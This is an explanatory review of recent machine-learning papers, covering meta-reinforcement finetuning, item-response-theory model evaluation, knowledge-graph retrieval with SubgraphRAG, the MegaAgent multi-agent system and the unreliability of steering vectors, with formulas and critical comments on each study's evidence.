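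MRT also uses more computation in training, since the model has to answer from many intermediate points. Qu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal total computation, so it is unclear how many questions a model must answer before it saves more computation than the extra training used. The method also needs answers that software can mark right or wrong, which is easy in competition maths but hard for medical advice. The paper later appeared at the main ICML conference as *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025).

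### Comparing scores from different tests

A hospital that wants to compare two models may have only a score for each on a different set of questions, because privacy rules prevent hospitals from sharing their data. The raw scores can then be misleading. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, address this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale:

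$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}.$$

A model of ability 1 answers about 73% of questions of difficulty 0 correctly, but only 27% of questions of difficulty 2. If one hospital tests it on the hard questions while another tests a model of ability 0 on the easy ones, the weaker model wins by 50% to 27%. Anyone who knows the difficulties can correct for this by solving the formula for ability:

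$$\text{ability}=\text{difficulty}+\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where p is the share of correct answers. This gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the first model and 0 for the second, which restores the right order.

Finding the difficulties takes the most computation, because many models normally have to answer every question. Truong and colleagues used existing results from 172 language models on 217,268 questions in 22 datasets to train a simple model that predicts a question's difficulty from its text. Its predictions worked about as well as difficulties estimated directly from the answers. They call this amortized calibration, because the predictor is trained once and can then be used on questions that no model has answered yet.

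Once the questions' difficulties are known, software can choose each question based on the model's answers so far. The information from one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%. In simulations with 200 artificial test takers, this adaptive testing needed on average 53% fewer questions than random selection to reach the same reliability, and up to 86% fewer.

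Truong and colleagues estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and predicted which of 50 others it would answer correctly. The Rasch model scored 0.78 on a measure where 0.5 is random guessing, while the raw average scored 0.5. This headline comparison is weaker than it looks, because a raw average gives every question the same chance of a correct answer and so could hardly do better than guessing. A fairer test used sets of 100 questions chosen to be easy or hard. The Rasch estimates were consistent with the model's ability on the full dataset, while the raw averages often missed it by a wide margin.

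The method can also track changes in a model over time. On AIR-Bench, a safety test, four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had abilities of 0.79, 0.99, 0.02 and −0.63, in order of release. Safety rose slightly from March to June 2023 and then fell twice. On a question of difficulty 0, the chance of a safe answer dropped from 73% for the June 2023 version to 35% for the last one, released in January 2024. Truong and colleagues also conclude that safety improved until June 2023 and then declined, but they mistakenly date the last version to January 2023 and so place it first.

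A single ability score also hides differences between subjects. Predictions improved modestly when each model was given a separate ability score for each dataset, as expected if some models are good at maths but poor at medicine. The difficulty predictor could also fail on unfamiliar material, such as a hospital's own notes. Truong and colleagues suggest that difficulty may reflect how much a question differs from a model's training data, which would tie their method closely to distribution shift, but they leave this for later research.

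Truong and colleagues published the paper in the ICML 2025 proceedings and built adaptive testing into HELM, a widely used framework for evaluating language models. One remaining problem is that reliable estimates with item response theory require data from hundreds or even thousands of reference models, according to *BayesAME* (2026). That paper also reports that existing confidence intervals often fail to reflect the true uncertainty, which makes it hard to know when to stop an adaptive test.

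### Looking up facts in a knowledge graph

Retrieval-augmented generation usually fetches passages of text. In *Simple Is Effective*, Li, Miao and Li (2024) instead fetch facts from a knowledge graph, a database of statements that each link two things. To answer "Which river flows through Mozart's birthplace?", a system needs the statements that Mozart's birthplace is Salzburg and that the Salzach flows through Salzburg. The second does not mention Mozart, so a search for statements that resemble the question may miss it.

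Their system, SubgraphRAG, uses a small neural network to score all nearby statements in parallel. Each score depends on the statement's meaning and its position in the graph, which covers how it connects to the things named in the question and in which direction the links run. The 100 highest-scoring statements go to a language model, with instructions to answer from them and explain the reasoning. The language model needs no fine-tuning, even if a team switches to a different one or updates the graph.

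Li and colleagues tested the system on WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions about Freebase, a knowledge graph that Google has shut down. On WebQSP, the retrieved statements included 94% of the correct answers on average, and retrieval took 6 seconds of computing. GNN-RAG, a competing system, retrieved 82% in 68 seconds. These times exclude querying the graph.

With GPT-4o and 200 statements, SubgraphRAG gave at least one correct answer to 91% of WebQSP questions and 67% of the harder CWQ questions. An older system, ToG, did about equally well on CWQ but called its language model six to eight times per question instead of once. This measure is generous, since a response with one right name and three wrong ones counts as a success.

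Li and colleagues therefore also used a score that penalizes false answers more than missing ones. On CWQ, giving GPT-4o mini 500 statements instead of 100 raised the share of questions with a correct answer from 70% to 73% but lowered this score from 64.2 to 62.8. These figures leave out questions whose answers are missing from the graph, so they don't show how often the system invents an answer when it should decline, which is important in real use.

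Bad retrieval can make a model less accurate than no retrieval. A small Llama model gave a correct answer to 52% of WebQSP questions without retrieved facts and to 87% with facts retrieved by SubgraphRAG. When Li and colleagues gave it random statements with the correct answers removed, its score fell to 34%.

They also found that over half of WebQSP's test questions, or variants of them, appear in CWQ's training data, and the other way round. They retrained a competitor that had used both sets, which made the comparison fairer. The overlap also makes it hard to judge how well their own retriever copes with unfamiliar questions. Despite the overlap, GPT-4o's success rate dropped from 67% to 55% when they trained the retriever on WebQSP and used it on CWQ. Retrieving 500 statements raised it to 63%.

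SubgraphRAG needs an existing knowledge graph, but most organizations have documents instead. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes software that extracts a graph from the documents and summarizes its main clusters. This helps with broad questions about a whole collection, but any extraction mistakes would add false facts to the graph the model relies on.

### A team of agents from one instruction

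*All It Takes Is One Prompt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several agents that needs only one instruction from the user. In many such systems, a person has to decide in advance what each agent does and which agents it communicates with. Here, a boss agent divides the task and writes instructions for other agents, which can recruit agents of their own. The groups work in parallel. Each agent keeps a checklist, the head of each group reviews its work, and the boss reviews the final results.

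Wang and colleagues describe the system, called MegaAgent, more fully in *MegaAgent* (2024). In one test, they asked it to write a Gobang game with a computer opponent. Gobang is a board game in which the first player to get five pieces in a row wins. MegaAgent created seven agents and produced a working game in 800 seconds. Four competing systems failed, usually because the program did not run or the computer opponent could not move.

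With parallel work removed from the system, it took 4,505 seconds to produce a working game. With monitoring removed, it finished in 300 seconds, but the game did not end properly when someone won. Monitoring therefore took up most of the time, but it caught this error.

In a second, much larger test, Wang and colleagues told MegaAgent to act as the leader of a nation and develop policies for it. The system created 590 agents and wrote a full set of policies in 2,991 seconds. They emphasize that this is only 5 seconds per agent, compared with 40 for the fastest competitor, but that measure improves whenever a system adds more agents. MegaAgent took longer overall than the other four systems, although it was the only one to finish the task.

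There is little evidence that the policies were good. Wang and colleagues had five language models judge whether each of 31 policies was reasonable, and on average the models approved 27. They had checked the models by asking them to tell real national policies from texts such as conversations and meeting summaries, but a model can pass that test without being able to tell a good health policy from a bad one.

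This coordination takes many tokens. The board game used 1.2 million, with about 17 tokens of input for every token of output, mostly because the agents had to read each other's messages. The policies used 8.8 million. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents write their own checklists, so a mistake in a checklist can spread.

MegaAgent beat the other multi-agent systems on three of four standard coding and maths tests and came a close second on the fourth. The comparison did not include GPT-4o, the model it runs on, working alone. This is a serious gap, because *Self-design Meta-agent System* (2025) found that many automatically designed multi-agent systems did little or no better on complex problems than a single model reasoning step by step. A company considering such a system has good reason to first try one agent with the same budget.

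### When steering makes things worse

Steering vectors offer a cheap way to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. To make one for honesty, a researcher runs the model on questions with an honest answer attached, and again with a dishonest one. The steering vector is the average difference in the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal activity:

$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+-a_i^-\right).$$

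Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations with the honest and dishonest answers to question i. When someone later uses the model, software adds s to its activations to make honest answers more likely.

In the poster *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, presented in Singapore, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable steering vectors are. They made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, a small language model from 2023, using 250 examples for each vector and testing it on 500 others. The average effect was in the intended direction, but the vectors made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

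The researchers found that the clearest predictor of these failures was whether the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose two examples of one behaviour give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), while two examples of another give (1, 3) and (1, −3). The averages, (3, 0) and (1, 0), point the same way. For the first behaviour, each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the average (1 means exactly the same direction). For the second, the similarity is only 0.32, so the average describes neither example well. Steering also worked better when activations for the desired and undesired answers formed clearly separate groups along the vector.

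Rewording the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven types of prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but no type was clearly better than the others.

These results build on work by Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), who studied several models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and found that the success of steering depended mostly on the behaviour and its dataset. For some behaviours, reasonable changes to the prompt were enough to make a vector fail.

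Joschka Braun developed the work further in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, completed in June 2025 and posted online in February 2026. Braun concludes that the method is often too simple because it adds the same vector every time, while the model may represent a behaviour in a more complicated way that no single direction captures. This explanation fits the results, but the thesis uses the same model and the same 36 multiple-choice datasets as the poster, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to larger models or to ordinary conversation.

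As a practical check from the thesis, a developer can measure how well the training examples agree before using a steering vector. Poor agreement is a good reason to try another method. Even when the examples agree well, Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the vector can still fail if users word their requests differently.
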